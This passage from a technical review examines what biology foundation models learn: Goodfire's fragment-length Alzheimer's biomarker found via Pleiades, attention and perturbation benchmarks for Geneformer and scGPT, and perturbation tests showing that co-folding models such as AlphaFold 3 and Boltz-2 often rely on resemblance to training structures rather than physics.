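Most of these studies checked a network against known biology. In January 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire reported a finding its researchers had not expected in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. The finding came from studying Pleiades, a model with seven billion weights from the company Prima Mente.

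Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente trained its model Pleiades on human DNA, including such fragments, and on the methyl groups attached to it, which help control gene activity. Prima Mente then trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease, using blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had the disease, and they were similar in age and sex to the others.

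Goodfire first trained probes on the activations for single fragments. The probes predicted both methylation and fragment length accurately, but this did not show which one the classifier used. The team therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on Pleiades' last layer and estimated each feature's influence from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the feature changed slightly. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. Goodfire had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's.

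The activations for different lengths formed a U-shaped curve when plotted in three dimensions. The curve bent unusually near some lengths with a known meaning, such as 167 DNA letters, roughly the amount that wraps around one protein spool plus a short linker. This is weaker evidence than the nine features, especially since Goodfire describes the curvature at 167 as a minimum in one place and a peak in another.

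The better test used fragment lengths without Pleiades. The team took seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. They repeatedly resampled the 81 people and kept the 11 measures that proved useful in at least 90% of the samples. They combined these into one score with a simple formula, logistic regression, and then tried it on 25 people from a separate study, OPTIMA, who differed in age and in how doctors had made the diagnosis.

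The results are AUROC values. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen person without the disease. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Measures in the formula | AUROC in the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell type the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
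| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length did better than guessing, but with 25 people the intervals overlap too much to show that it is better than methylation. The combined formula scored only 0.51 on a set of Parkinson's patients. This would be expected if the formula detects something specific to Alzheimer's, but it could also have failed because it is sensitive to differences between datasets. Goodfire calls the work an early proof of concept and says tests on larger groups are under way.

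By studying Pleiades, the researchers learned which signal to test. The evidence for the marker comes from the patients, and anyone who had thought to measure fragment length could have collected it without a neural network. But blood contains so many possible signals that knowing which to try first is valuable.

Even if the marker holds up, it may not cause the disease. Fragments might have unusual lengths because Alzheimer's changes how cells die. Altering the fragments would then do nothing for the patient, though measuring them could still help doctors diagnose the disease. Another illness or a drug that is common among patients might also affect fragment lengths. So might sample handling, since blood cells that break down in a tube before processing release long pieces of DNA. A marker that reflects how a clinic stores its blood samples would fail as soon as the clinic changed its routine.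 Success in a second group makes a quirk of one laboratory less likely, but both groups could share the same problem.

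## Single-cell models: genes that vary together and genes that control each other

ESM-2 predicts contacts in proteins from amino acids that evolved together. Single-cell models learn from genes that are active together, and biologists hope these models reveal which genes control which. Almost every cell in the body has the same genes, but a neuron and a liver cell use different ones. A cell that uses a gene copies it into RNA, and biologists call the amount of RNA the gene's expression. They can now measure the expression of thousands of genes in each of millions of cells.

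The two most studied models trained on such data are Geneformer and scGPT. Geneformer takes a list of a cell's genes, ranked by expression, and learns to predict genes hidden during training. scGPT takes the expression values and learns to predict hidden values. The largest version of Geneformer in these studies has 316 million weights and learned from about 100 million cells, while scGPT learned from about 33 million.

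Some genes contain the instructions for transcription factors, proteins that turn other genes up or down. A map of these links would help explain how cells develop and which genes a drug should target. Researchers usually look for the map in the models' attention heads. For each gene, a head gives every gene in the cell's list a weight, where the weights add up to 1, and copies information in those proportions. The developers of both models promoted reading a large weight between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other, though this reading may be wrong.

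### Why joint variation does not reveal control

Suppose that gene A turns on genes B and C, which have no effect on each other. In invented units, A varies between cells with a variance of 1, and B and C each equal A plus their own random noise, also with a variance of 1. The correlations are then

corr(A, B) = corr(A, C) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71,

corr(B, C) = 1/2 = 0.5.

B and C vary together, although neither controls the other. A model can therefore predict B more accurately by attending to C, especially in cells where the measurement missed A, which happens often.

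As with the barometer, perfect measurements would not solve the problem. Suppose instead that B drives A and A drives C. If B has a variance of 2 and A equals half of B plus noise with a variance of 1/2, all three correlations are exactly the same as before. But switching off B now lowers C, whereas in the first case it leaves C unchanged. Biologists can do such experiments with CRISPR, a tool that can turn a chosen gene down or up, but Geneformer and scGPT learned mostly from cells that had not been altered in this way.

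### What the attention patterns contain

The most thorough test of these attention patterns is by Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*. It compared the weights with TRRUST, a database of transcription factors and their known targets, and with STRING, a database of proteins that interact. The scores are AUROC values, here the chance that a known pair gets a larger weight than a pair not in the database. These are some of the results for Geneformer, whose 18 layers the study numbers from 0 to 17:

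| Layer | Interacting proteins (STRING) | Known regulation (TRRUST) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| 13 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 15 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 17 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Simple correlation, no model | 0.56 | 0.65 |

The first layer matches protein interactions best, and later layers tend to match regulation better, though unevenly. Matches with databases of genes that work in the same pathway or process were barely better than chance in every layer. The regulation column uses only 175 known pairs. However, the study also tested the nine transcription factors with at least four known targets separately, and layer 13 did better than chance for all nine.

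The February preprint's title, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, overstates the role of co-expression, and Posner and colleagues repeat the claim. When Kendiukhov controlled for how closely each pair of genes correlates, 97% of the match with TRRUST remained. Properties of single genes explain much more of the match. Removing the part explained by the genes' own expression statistics cut the score for attention from 0.66 to 0.54, while the score for simple correlation fell only from 0.63 to 0.62. For example, an attention head that gave large weights to all highly expressed genes would match many known pairs if well-studied regulators and targets tend to be highly expressed. The late layers seem to contain some information about regulation, but a large attention weight is weak evidence that one particular gene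 controls another.

There is better evidence that such models learn what distinguishes cell types. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of scGPT and another model, Cell2Sentence, to identify blood and brain cells. They then traced each classifier's output back through the network to the input genes. The genes that contributed most included many established markers of the cell type, far more than ranking genes by expression would give. When two similar cell types shared a marker, it helped distinguish them mainly in combination with other genes.

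### Predicting which genes will change

Kendiukhov also tested whether attention weights predict the results of CRISPR experiments. The data came from more than 640,000 leukaemia cells, in which researchers had turned down about 2,000 genes, one per cell. For each of 280 of these genes, Kendiukhov ranked about 2,000 others by their attention weights and checked whether those that changed came near the top. The weights came from layer 13, chosen in advance using separate data on brain cells. The AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.703 for simple correlation.

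Ranking the genes by how much their expression normally varies scored 0.881. This baseline ranking is the same whichever gene the researchers turned down. It works because highly variable genes are more likely to show a measurable change, whatever the cause. Combining variance with average expression and the share of cells in which a gene is undetected raised the score to 0.895. Adding attention weights to these three statistics lowered the score by 0.0004.

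In retinal cells, attention scored 0.75 and correlation scored 0.66. But the three statistics scored 0.942, and adding attention raised this by only 0.0001, so attention's lead over correlation is weak evidence of regulation. Attention was apparently a better stand-in for the properties of single genes. When researchers turned genes up instead of down in leukaemia cells, attention did worse than correlation.

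These results are a good reason not to use attention weights to predict which genes will change. They are weaker evidence about whether the weights contain information about regulation, because a gene can control another without causing much change if other genes compensate. To check whether the test was too insensitive, Kendiukhov simulated cells with known regulation, and the method detected it easily. But the simulation gave every gene the same variance, which removed the best baseline, so it does not show that the method would detect real regulation when single-gene statistics already score 0.895.

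### Predicting how much each gene changes

A model could predict the effects of a perturbation well even if its attention weights were uninformative. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested the predictions directly in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, comparing five foundation models, including Geneformer and scGPT, and two other neural networks against very simple methods.

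Their first test used leukaemia cells in which researchers had turned up 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The team trained the models on all the single genes and half the pairs, and tested them on the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random splits. The main baseline adds the two separate effects:

prediction for A and B together = (expression with A) + (expression with B) − (normal expression).

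Expression is measured on a logarithmic scale. If a gene's level is normally 5 and rises to 6 with A and to 7 with B, the baseline predicts 6 + 7 − 5 = 8. Every model had a substantially larger error than the baseline across the 1,000 most highly expressed genes.

The additive baseline can't predict the cases of most interest to biologists, in which two genes together have an effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects. The team found 5,035 such interactions among 124,000 possible ones. None of the models identified them better than a baseline that always predicts no change, which flags an interaction wherever the additive baseline predicts a large change. For most genes, scGPT and two other models made the same prediction whichever pair of genes the researchers had activated.

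The second test covered single genes that the models had never seen anyone perturb, in two datasets from leukaemia cells and one from retinal cells. Here knowledge from millions of cells ought to help most. One baseline predicted the average of the training perturbations for every new one. Another was a linear model:

expression of gene g after perturbing gene p = average of g + (10 numbers for g) × W × (10 numbers for p),

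where W is a 10-by-10 table of weights fitted to the data. No neural network consistently beat either baseline.

The team also used the linear model to test what the foundation models had learned, by replacing its numbers for each gene with those from scGPT or another foundation model, scFoundation. The linear model then predicted better than the average did, but not consistently better than when its numbers were calculated from the small training set. Its predictions were consistently best when the numbers for each perturbed gene came from CRISPR experiments on a different cell line. That made the task easier, since researchers had already perturbed the same genes in other cells. The result still fits the three-gene example, because those experiments contain information about control that undisturbed cells do not.

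Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check their code, which makes a simple mistake less likely. They acknowledge that they used only four datasets and that Geneformer's developers had left cancer cells out of its training data because those cells have many mutations.

### Better measures and newer models

In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), working at Pfizer, also beat the best neural networks with a simple baseline. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports a similar result for an easier task, predicting how new groups of cells respond to a stimulus already seen in other cells.

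The main dispute is about how to score predictions. *Systema* compared scGPT and two other networks with simple averages on ten datasets, and the averages did about as well. A model can score well by predicting systematic variation, the differences from unperturbed cells that perturbed cells share whichever gene researchers changed, without predicting anything specific to one gene. *Systema* therefore proposes evaluating models on more than systematic variation.

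Measures can also give conflicting results. If three genes change by 1, 2 and 3, and a model predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is perfect but the errors are twice as large as for predicting no change. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they combined scGPT with a newer network, STATE, and trained both on simulated cells. The combined model's predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with the main changes, but its typical error over all genes was 0.855, compared with 0.606 for predicting the average. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites recent benchmarks with measures on which foundation models do better, and considers the matter undecided. It recommends choosing the measure to suit the intended use, which seems right. Someone looking for a drug target may only need to know which few genes change most, whereas someone simulating a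 whole cell also needs the sizes of the changes.

Some developers have changed the training data, and others have restricted the model's attention. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* describes LPM, a model trained on data from perturbation experiments. Unlike any of the models it was tested against, LPM can predict the effects of both chemicals and genetic changes. *Integrating gene regulatory priors into Transformer attention with scTransformer* (2026) describes a network that allows attention only between transcription factors and the targets listed for them in existing databases. This should make the attention weights easier to interpret, but the network cannot show a link missing from the databases.

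### When removing one component changes nothing

To look for heads that specialise in regulation, Kendiukhov also ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well they matched TRRUST and removed the best ones. Removing the top 50 lowered the score for predicting CRISPR results from 0.704 to 0.701, while removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones.

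I doubt that this follows.

The starting score of 0.704 is layer 13's score. If the study took its attention weights from that layer throughout, removing heads from later layers, where the match with TRRUST is strongest, could not have changed the score. That would explain why removing every head in layer 14 left it at exactly 0.704. Removing the top-ranked heads also changed Geneformer's own output 23 times as much as removing random ones. In a separate, more informative test on scGPT, removing the 20 top-ranked heads did less damage than removing 20 random ones for immune and kidney cells and more for brain cells, but the differences were always within the random variation. Information about regulation therefore seems to be spread over many heads.

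Removing components one at a time can be misleading when several do the same job. Suppose a model gives the right answer a score of 10 if either component X or component Y works, and 0 if neither does. Removing just one of them changes nothing, because the other is enough. A ranking by single removals would therefore put both at the bottom, although removing both lowers the score to 0.

Activation patching has the same problem. Researchers can patch in two directions, either disrupting one component in a normal run or restoring one component in a disrupted run. In this example, disrupting X has an effect of 0, but restoring it has an effect of 10. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two effects differ by an interaction term:

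effect of disrupting X = effect of restoring X + interaction,

interaction = (score with both) − (score with only X) − (score with only Y) + (score with neither).

Here the interaction is 10 − 10 − 10 + 0 = −10, which exactly cancels the effect of restoring X.

The team found real cases in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on a task where the model must work out which of two people a sentence refers to. Restoring one attention head had an effect of 2.58, the largest of any head, but disrupting it had an effect of only 0.29, the twelfth largest. Disrupting a backup head had an effect of 0.05, which rose to 0.31 once the researchers had disabled the main heads. Restoring and disrupting gave almost identical rankings on a task where the two inputs differed by a single word, but very different rankings when the inputs were less alike. This could have affected the arithmetic study too,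 but Nikankin and colleagues also removed neurons in groups, which partly guards against it.

Single-cell models show the same problem. In the preprint's patching experiments on scGPT, Kendiukhov compared the total effect with the sum of the components' separate effects. The gap was larger than measurement noise could explain in 10 of 16 comparisons. Kendiukhov could rank fewer than 7% of component pairs by importance with certainty, even under the mildest assumptions about interactions.

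### Counting every feature in one layer

The choice of which components to test can also bias the results. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) traced connections between sparse autoencoder features. For Geneformer, it chose 30 features per layer from those that best matched known biology. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) then traced all 4,065 layer 5 features that were active often enough. The method sets one feature to zero and counts a connection to each later feature that changes strongly and consistently.

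| | Selected features | All features |
|---|---|---|
| Features traced | 30 | 4,065 |
| Connections found | 52,116 | 1,393,850 |
| Cells per feature | 200 | 20 |
| Later layers checked | 12 | 3 |
| Average connections per feature | 1,737 | 343 |
| The same, per later layer checked | 145 | 114 |

The complete count included important features that the selection had missed. Eight of the 20 features with the most connections matched no known biological process, including the third on the list, which had 1,951 connections. A study of only labelled features would miss all eight. But Kendiukhov exaggerates in describing the network as dominated by unlabelled features. They make up 40% of the top 20 and about 46% of all features, so the most connected features are no less likely to have a label than the rest.

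The study also removed features in groups of three and compared the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. For features from the same biological process, the joint effect averaged only 0.59 times the sum. The study calls this redundancy, but it is the opposite of the example with X and Y, where the joint effect is far larger than the sum. Each group contained one feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11, so the features may partly work as a chain, where removing any one does much of the damage and removing a second adds little. The study tested only eight groups, so backups could still exist elsewhere in the network.

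Even the complete count would miss a feature if another feature could fully take over its role, because it removed only one feature at a time. Tracing the 4,065 features took 17.7 hours on a laptop. At that rate, testing all of the roughly 8.3 million pairs would take about four years.

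## Predicting how drugs bind to proteins: physics or resemblance to known structures

Most drugs work by binding to a protein, often in a pocket on its surface. Chemists who know how a molecule sits in the pocket can redesign it to bind more tightly. Co-folding models predict the protein's shape and the position of the small molecule, called the ligand, at the same time. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, and others include Chai-1, Boltz-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom. The main evidence about how these models reach their answers comes from changing their inputs and checking the predicted structures, not from examining their activations.

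### From a sequence to a bound structure

AlphaFold 3, described in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024), takes a protein's amino acid sequence and a line of text that describes the ligand's atoms and bonds. It also uses an alignment of related sequences and the known structures of similar proteins, called templates. A large network turns these inputs into a list of 128 numbers for every pair of tokens, where a token is usually an amino acid or a single atom of the ligand. A second network starts with random positions for all the atoms and removes the randomness step by step to produce a structure. The developers trained it by adding noise to the atom positions in measured structures and scoring how closely it recovered the original positions.

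Each random start can give a different structure, so researchers often generate 25 and keep the one with the highest confidence score, which the model also computes. They measure the error in the ligand's position with the root-mean-square deviation,

RMSD = √(average of d²),

where d is the distance between an atom's predicted and measured positions once the two pockets are lined up. An RMSD below 2 ångströms, slightly more than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms, usually counts as correct. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, report that AlphaFold 3 got about 81% of ligands right on a standard test called PoseBusters. The best earlier method that also had to find the pocket got 38%.

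A model could place a ligand correctly by representing the forces that hold it there or by relying on similar known structures. For example, the fuel molecule ATP has negatively charged phosphate groups, and positively charged amino acids hold it in the pocket of an enzyme called CDK2. A model that represented these forces would put ATP there. But the public archive of protein structures contains many related enzymes with ATP in the same place, so a model could also find the position by resemblance. Abramson and colleagues cite AlphaFold 3's improved predictions for antibodies in suggesting that such models can capture the chemistry and physics of some interactions without relying on alignments.

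### Spoiling the pocket

Masters and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by changing CDK2 so that ATP should no longer bind. They tested AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom. With the normal protein, the RMSD ranged from 0.2 ångströms for AlphaFold 3 to 2.2 for RoseTTAFold All-Atom. The team then replaced the 11 amino acids whose side chains touch ATP. In one version they all became glycine, which has almost no side chain. In another they became phenylalanine, whose bulky, water-repelling rings should fill the pocket. In a third, each became an amino acid with very different properties, chosen using the distance

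√[(difference in polarity / σₚ)² + (difference in volume / σᵥ)²],

where σₚ and σᵥ put the two properties on a common scale. For example, the positively charged lysine became glycine, and the small alanine became the bulky tryptophan.

The researchers also altered the ligands. They replaced ATP's phosphates with one, two or three positively charged groups, which the pocket should repel. For another enzyme, glucose dehydrogenase, they added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, making it bulkier and blocking the hydrogen bonds that hold it in place. To check their expectations, they simulated the forces between the atoms and estimated how likely each ligand was to be in the pocket.

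| Change | Chance of binding in the simulation | What the models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None (CDK2 and ATP) | 61% | All four placed ATP correctly or nearly so |
| Pocket changed to glycine | 42% | All four kept ATP in much the same position |
| Pocket changed to phenylalanine | 0% | Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold left ATP inside; the others shifted it but still favoured the pocket |
| Pocket changed to dissimilar amino acids | 0% | All four kept ATP in the pocket |
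| Phosphates changed to positive groups | 0% | With three groups, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the ligand partly out; the others barely moved it |
| One methyl group on glucose | 81% | Chai-1 moved glucose out; the others barely moved it |
| Two to six methyl groups | 6% or less | AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold gradually moved it out; Boltz-1 kept it close to its original position |

The phenylalanine and dissimilar pockets are the best evidence against the models. In these pockets, ATP had either no room or nothing to hold it, and several predicted structures had overlapping atoms. The glycine test is much weaker evidence, because ATP also touches the protein's backbone, which the changes didn't alter, and in the simulation it was still bound 42% of the time. The glucose test counts slightly against Masters and colleagues' interpretation. They credit Chai-1 with responding as expected to the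 first methyl group, but in their simulation glucose had an 81% chance of staying, so the three models that hardly moved it were closer to the physics.

Because the models had trained on CDK2 with ATP, the team repeated the pocket changes on a structure that none of them had trained on, the enzyme MEK1 bound to an inhibitor. RoseTTAFold All-Atom never placed the inhibitor correctly. The other three models did, and they predicted almost the same position after every change.

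The researchers also ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 other complexes. More than half of the positions it had predicted correctly stayed the same after each type of change. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, the share in the original position fell from 78% to between 42% and 52%. AlphaFold 3 therefore responds to the pocket in many cases, but its confidence score doesn't reliably indicate when it has failed to do so. These complexes come from a 2016 collection, so most were probably in its training data, and it might keep the original position less often with unfamiliar complexes.

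### Whether the altered proteins are a fair test

A protein with 11 phenylalanines in its pocket is an unusual input and might not fold at all, in which case no predicted ligand position would be right. Co-folding models also have to put the ligand somewhere, and they learn about binding from complexes in which the ligand bound. In effect, they predict where a ligand would sit if it were bound, and only a low confidence score can indicate that it isn't.

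Masters and colleagues themselves raise another problem. A search for relatives of the altered protein will probably find the same sequences and templates as before, so much of the input still describes a protein that binds ATP. This may explain much of AlphaFold 3's behaviour, but it is less convincing for Chai-1 and Boltz-1, which also kept ATP in the spoiled pockets. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* reports that AlphaFold 3's accuracy depends heavily on diverse alignments, while the accuracy of Chai-1 and Boltz-1 does not.

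Mutations that occur in patients are a fairer test. *Benchmarking Boltz-2 for relative kinase-inhibitor interaction patterns across conformational states* compared measured and predicted changes in how well cancer drugs work against mutated enzymes, and found a correlation of 0.72. One mutation makes dasatinib about 2,100 times less potent, and Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, predicted a factor of about 63. For ponatinib, which the mutation affects less, the measured factor was 5 and the predicted one about 3. Boltz-2 predicted the direction of both changes correctly but greatly underestimated the larger one. These are famous mutations that may well have appeared in its training data. Boltz-2 also predicts potency with a separate part of the network, so this success doesn't show that its predicted structures respond to mutations.

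The evidence on structures is less favourable. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compared predictions with the measured effects of mutations on protein shape and found similar limitations in AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* reports that predicted structures can stay the same when they should physically change, much as ESMFold's prediction for myoglobin did when two helices were missing.

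### Accuracy and similarity to the training data

Another way to test the models is to leave the proteins unaltered and check whether predictions are worse for unfamiliar ones. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, using Runs N' Poses, a benchmark they first released in 2025. It contains 2,600 complexes that became public after September 2021, the training data cutoff for AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and a fourth model, Protenix.

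For each complex, the team searched the older structures for the most similar one, using the score

similarity = 100 × (pocket coverage) × (ligand overlap).

Pocket coverage is the share of amino acids around the ligand that line up with those around the older ligand. Ligand overlap, from 0 to 1, measures how well the two ligands match in shape and in the placement of chemical features, such as charged groups, when one is laid over the other. If 80% of the pocket lines up and the overlap is 0.6, the similarity is 80 × 0.6 = 48. An almost identical ligand with an overlap of 0.9 scores only 18 if 20% of the pocket lines up. The score uses the ligand's measured position, so a familiar molecule that binds in a new way also counts as unfamiliar.

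A prediction counted as successful if its RMSD was below 2 ångströms and it also reproduced the distances between ligand and protein well. For all four models, the success rate rose steadily with similarity to known structures. IPT Online's *Co-Folding Models* reports a nearly linear trend and a success rate of about 20% for the least familiar complexes.

Such a slope alone doesn't prove that the models rely on resemblance, because unfamiliar complexes might be harder to predict. Škrinjar and colleagues checked this with docking, an older technique that tries many positions for the ligand and scores each with approximate physical formulas. When they gave a docking program the protein in its correct bound shape, it did about equally well at every level of similarity. This advantage is unrealistic in practice, but the test is a good control because it shows that the unfamiliar complexes are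 not physically unusual.

They also tested a copying method, which took the most similar training structure, laid the new ligand over the old one and adjusted it slightly to remove overlaps. Judged by RMSD alone, this came quite close to AlphaFold 3 on the more familiar complexes. That result overstates how well copying works, because the researchers used the correct answer to choose both the structure to copy and the best of 25 attempts. Still, if copying would also produce the correct prediction for a familiar complex, that prediction is hardly evidence that the model uses physics.

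The models usually found the right pocket even when they got the ligand's position wrong, so most failures were not due to completely new proteins. Their successes on unfamiliar complexes mainly involved ligands similar to many in the training data, such as molecules that help enzymes work. The team also tested Boltz-2, which was trained on nearly two more years of structures. More of the test complexes now resembled something in the training data, but Boltz-2 did not do discernibly better on those that were still unfamiliar.

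Given this slope, earlier high average scores on PoseBusters are weak evidence of how well models predict new kinds of binding. In PoseBusters, 87% of the complexes have a similarity above 50. Walters, in *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, shows eight that are nearly identical to structures deposited before 2021.

### When resemblance is a good guide

Relying on resemblance can be reasonable, because related proteins often bind the same molecule in the same way, having inherited the pocket from a common ancestor. Chemists also usually start from the closest known complex. About 75% of the ligands in Runs N' Poses have a similarity above 50, so a method that works only in familiar cases will still be useful for much of what researchers study.

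In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) tested co-folding models on 489 ligands that bind Mac1, a coronavirus protein domain. The ligands' measured positions had not been published. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 got about 70% right, Boltz-2 got 53%, and a docking program using one fixed Mac1 structure got 40%. AlphaFold 3's errors had no meaningful relation to how chemically similar a ligand was to the closest one in the training data.

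This study and Runs N' Poses measured different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Up to 326 of the project's earlier molecules were in public databases before the models' training data ended, so Mac1 itself was not new to the models. Molecules with different chemical formulas can also fill a pocket in similar ways, and the Mac1 ligands share several contacts with the protein. Kim and colleagues suggest that the models learn such patterns of contact rather than deeper physics. AlphaFold 3's errors in predicting the protein's movements support this. In 20 complexes, a loop swings open by about 8 ångströms, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these openings. It correctly predicted a smaller movement, a twist, in only 4 of 19 cases and wrongly predicted it in eight others.

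It is still uncertain which similarities to the training data matter most when models predict how tightly a ligand binds. In *MIRAGE* (2026), the correlation between measured binding strengths and those predicted by Nesso-1 rose from roughly 0.1 to 0.5 as the protein's family became better represented in the training data, but it did not rise with the ligand's similarity to training ligands. *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)*, however, found that Boltz-2 was better at picking out molecules that bind when they resembled ligands in its training data. Both results could be right, because the models and tasks differ.

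### Proteins with two shapes

Work on protein shapes had raised the same issue before these tests of drug binding. Some proteins, called fold switchers, can change from one fold to a very different one. A model that had learned the physics of folding should find both. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, tested 92 fold switchers, most of which were probably in the training data in both forms. They generated more than 280,000 structures with AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold 3 and methods designed to produce more varied predictions. Together, these found both folds for 32 of the 92 proteins. AlphaFold 3 by itself found both for seven. The models also correctly predicted one of seven test proteins outside the training data. Seven is a very small sample, and five of those proteins were relatives of a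 single bacterial protein, RfaH.

Chakravarty and colleagues found more direct evidence of memorisation in AlphaFold 2's predictions for RfaH itself. One part of this protein is a bundle of helices at rest and refolds into a flat sheet when the protein becomes active. AlphaFold 2 refines its predictions by passing them back through the network. With an alignment of RfaH's relatives and a single pass, it predicted the sheet. After two more passes, it predicted helices. When the researchers tried the alignments from those later passes with a single pass, AlphaFold 2 again predicted the sheet, so something other than the alignments was producing the helices.

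The team then supplied only the sequence of the part that refolds, without related sequences, and again allowed one pass. All 25 predictions were helices, but in experiments this part forms a sheet on its own. The wrong answer matched a structure that was probably in the training data, and there was no alignment it could have come from, so recall is the most likely explanation.

A follow-up, *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations* (Schafer and Porter, 2024), tested CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2's network trained on fewer structures, on eight fold switchers. The published version has a slightly more cautious title, *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*. A later review, *Fold-switching proteins*, reports that AlphaFold 3 and similar models still miss second folds even when the alignment clearly contains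 evidence for them. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* describes the same preference for a single dominant shape.

### The models of 2026

Newer models do better on unfamiliar complexes. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company spun off from Google DeepMind, announced IsoDDE, a system that more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least familiar group in Runs N' Poses. Dubach puts IsoDDE at 50% and AlphaFold 3 at roughly 23%. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, a public version of the benchmark, lists only 76 complexes in that group, but the improvement is large and comes where copying known structures should fail.

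IsoDDE's improvement could come from better physics or from more varied training examples. Walters notes in *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For* that the developers of another recent model, Pearl, had not disclosed the source of the synthetic structures they used in training. Without such details, outsiders can't tell how unfamiliar a test complex was to the model.

Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, studied Boltz-2 more closely, by estimating how often it would generate each possible structure, including very rare ones. The method repeatedly changes part of the random noise from which Boltz-2 builds a structure, and accepts each change with probability

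min(1, e^(V(old) − V(new))),

where V is a penalty that grows for kinds of structure the search has already visited often. If a change raises the penalty from 2 to 3, the method accepts it 37% of the time. This pushes the search towards rare structures, and a later calculation removes the effect of the push.

Hasyim applied the method to three complexes from Runs N' Poses. In the first, the correct position closely resembled a training structure, so physics and recall would give the same answer. In the second, the correct position resembled nothing in the training data, yet Boltz-2 gave it a 74% chance. In the third, Boltz-2 never produced the correct position. The three positions it produced instead were 20 to 28 ångströms away and resembled the training ligands several times more closely than the correct position did. Boltz-2 therefore seems to use resemblance in some cases and something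 more general in others.

The probabilities Boltz-2 assigns to protein shapes are often far from the physical ones. Chignolin, a tiny designed protein, is unfolded about 45% of the time in experiments, but Boltz-2 gives it a 0.0025% chance of leaving its folded shape. For EF-Tu, a bacterial protein with a compact and an open form, Boltz-2 occasionally generated a half-open shape that is absent from the training data. This shape is at an energy minimum under one standard set of force formulas, as a real intermediate should be, but not under a second set. Hasyim takes the half-open shape as a sign that Boltz-2 has learned more than the two known forms, which is plausible, but a network could also produce it by blending them.

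### What changing the input can reveal

If a model still places ATP in a pocket filled with phenylalanine, its prediction did not depend on there being room for ATP. This is causal evidence, like the result of swapping markers on chest X-rays, and it is what a chemist most needs to know before trusting a prediction.

However, several mechanisms could produce this result. The network might never compute whether the atoms fit, or it might compute this but give more weight to the alignment. The side chains in the pocket and the protein's overall fold might also each be enough to place ATP. Changing the side chains would then have no effect even if the network normally uses them, as with interchangeable components inside a network.

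A correct response to a change can also come from either physics or resemblance to known structures. Hasyim gave Boltz-2 an enzyme called p38α and a ligand that can bind to it in two places. Boltz-2 put the ligand in the main pocket with 99.97% probability. When Hasyim added a second drug that binds in the main pocket, Boltz-2 moved the first ligand to the other site with 99.99% probability. Both arrangements closely match structures in the training data, so Boltz-2 could have moved the ligand because of that resemblance rather than because two molecules can't occupy the same space.

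Removing inputs can narrow the possibilities, as Chakravarty and colleagues did by withholding the alignment. To learn how a co-folding model combines its evidence, researchers could patch the pocket's activations between AlphaFold 3's runs on normal CDK2 and on the version filled with phenylalanine, and find the layer at which patching starts to change ATP's predicted position. A probe for overlapping atoms could also show whether the network detects the clash even when it leaves ATP in place.

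## Fluid and weather models: physical features and tests outside the training data

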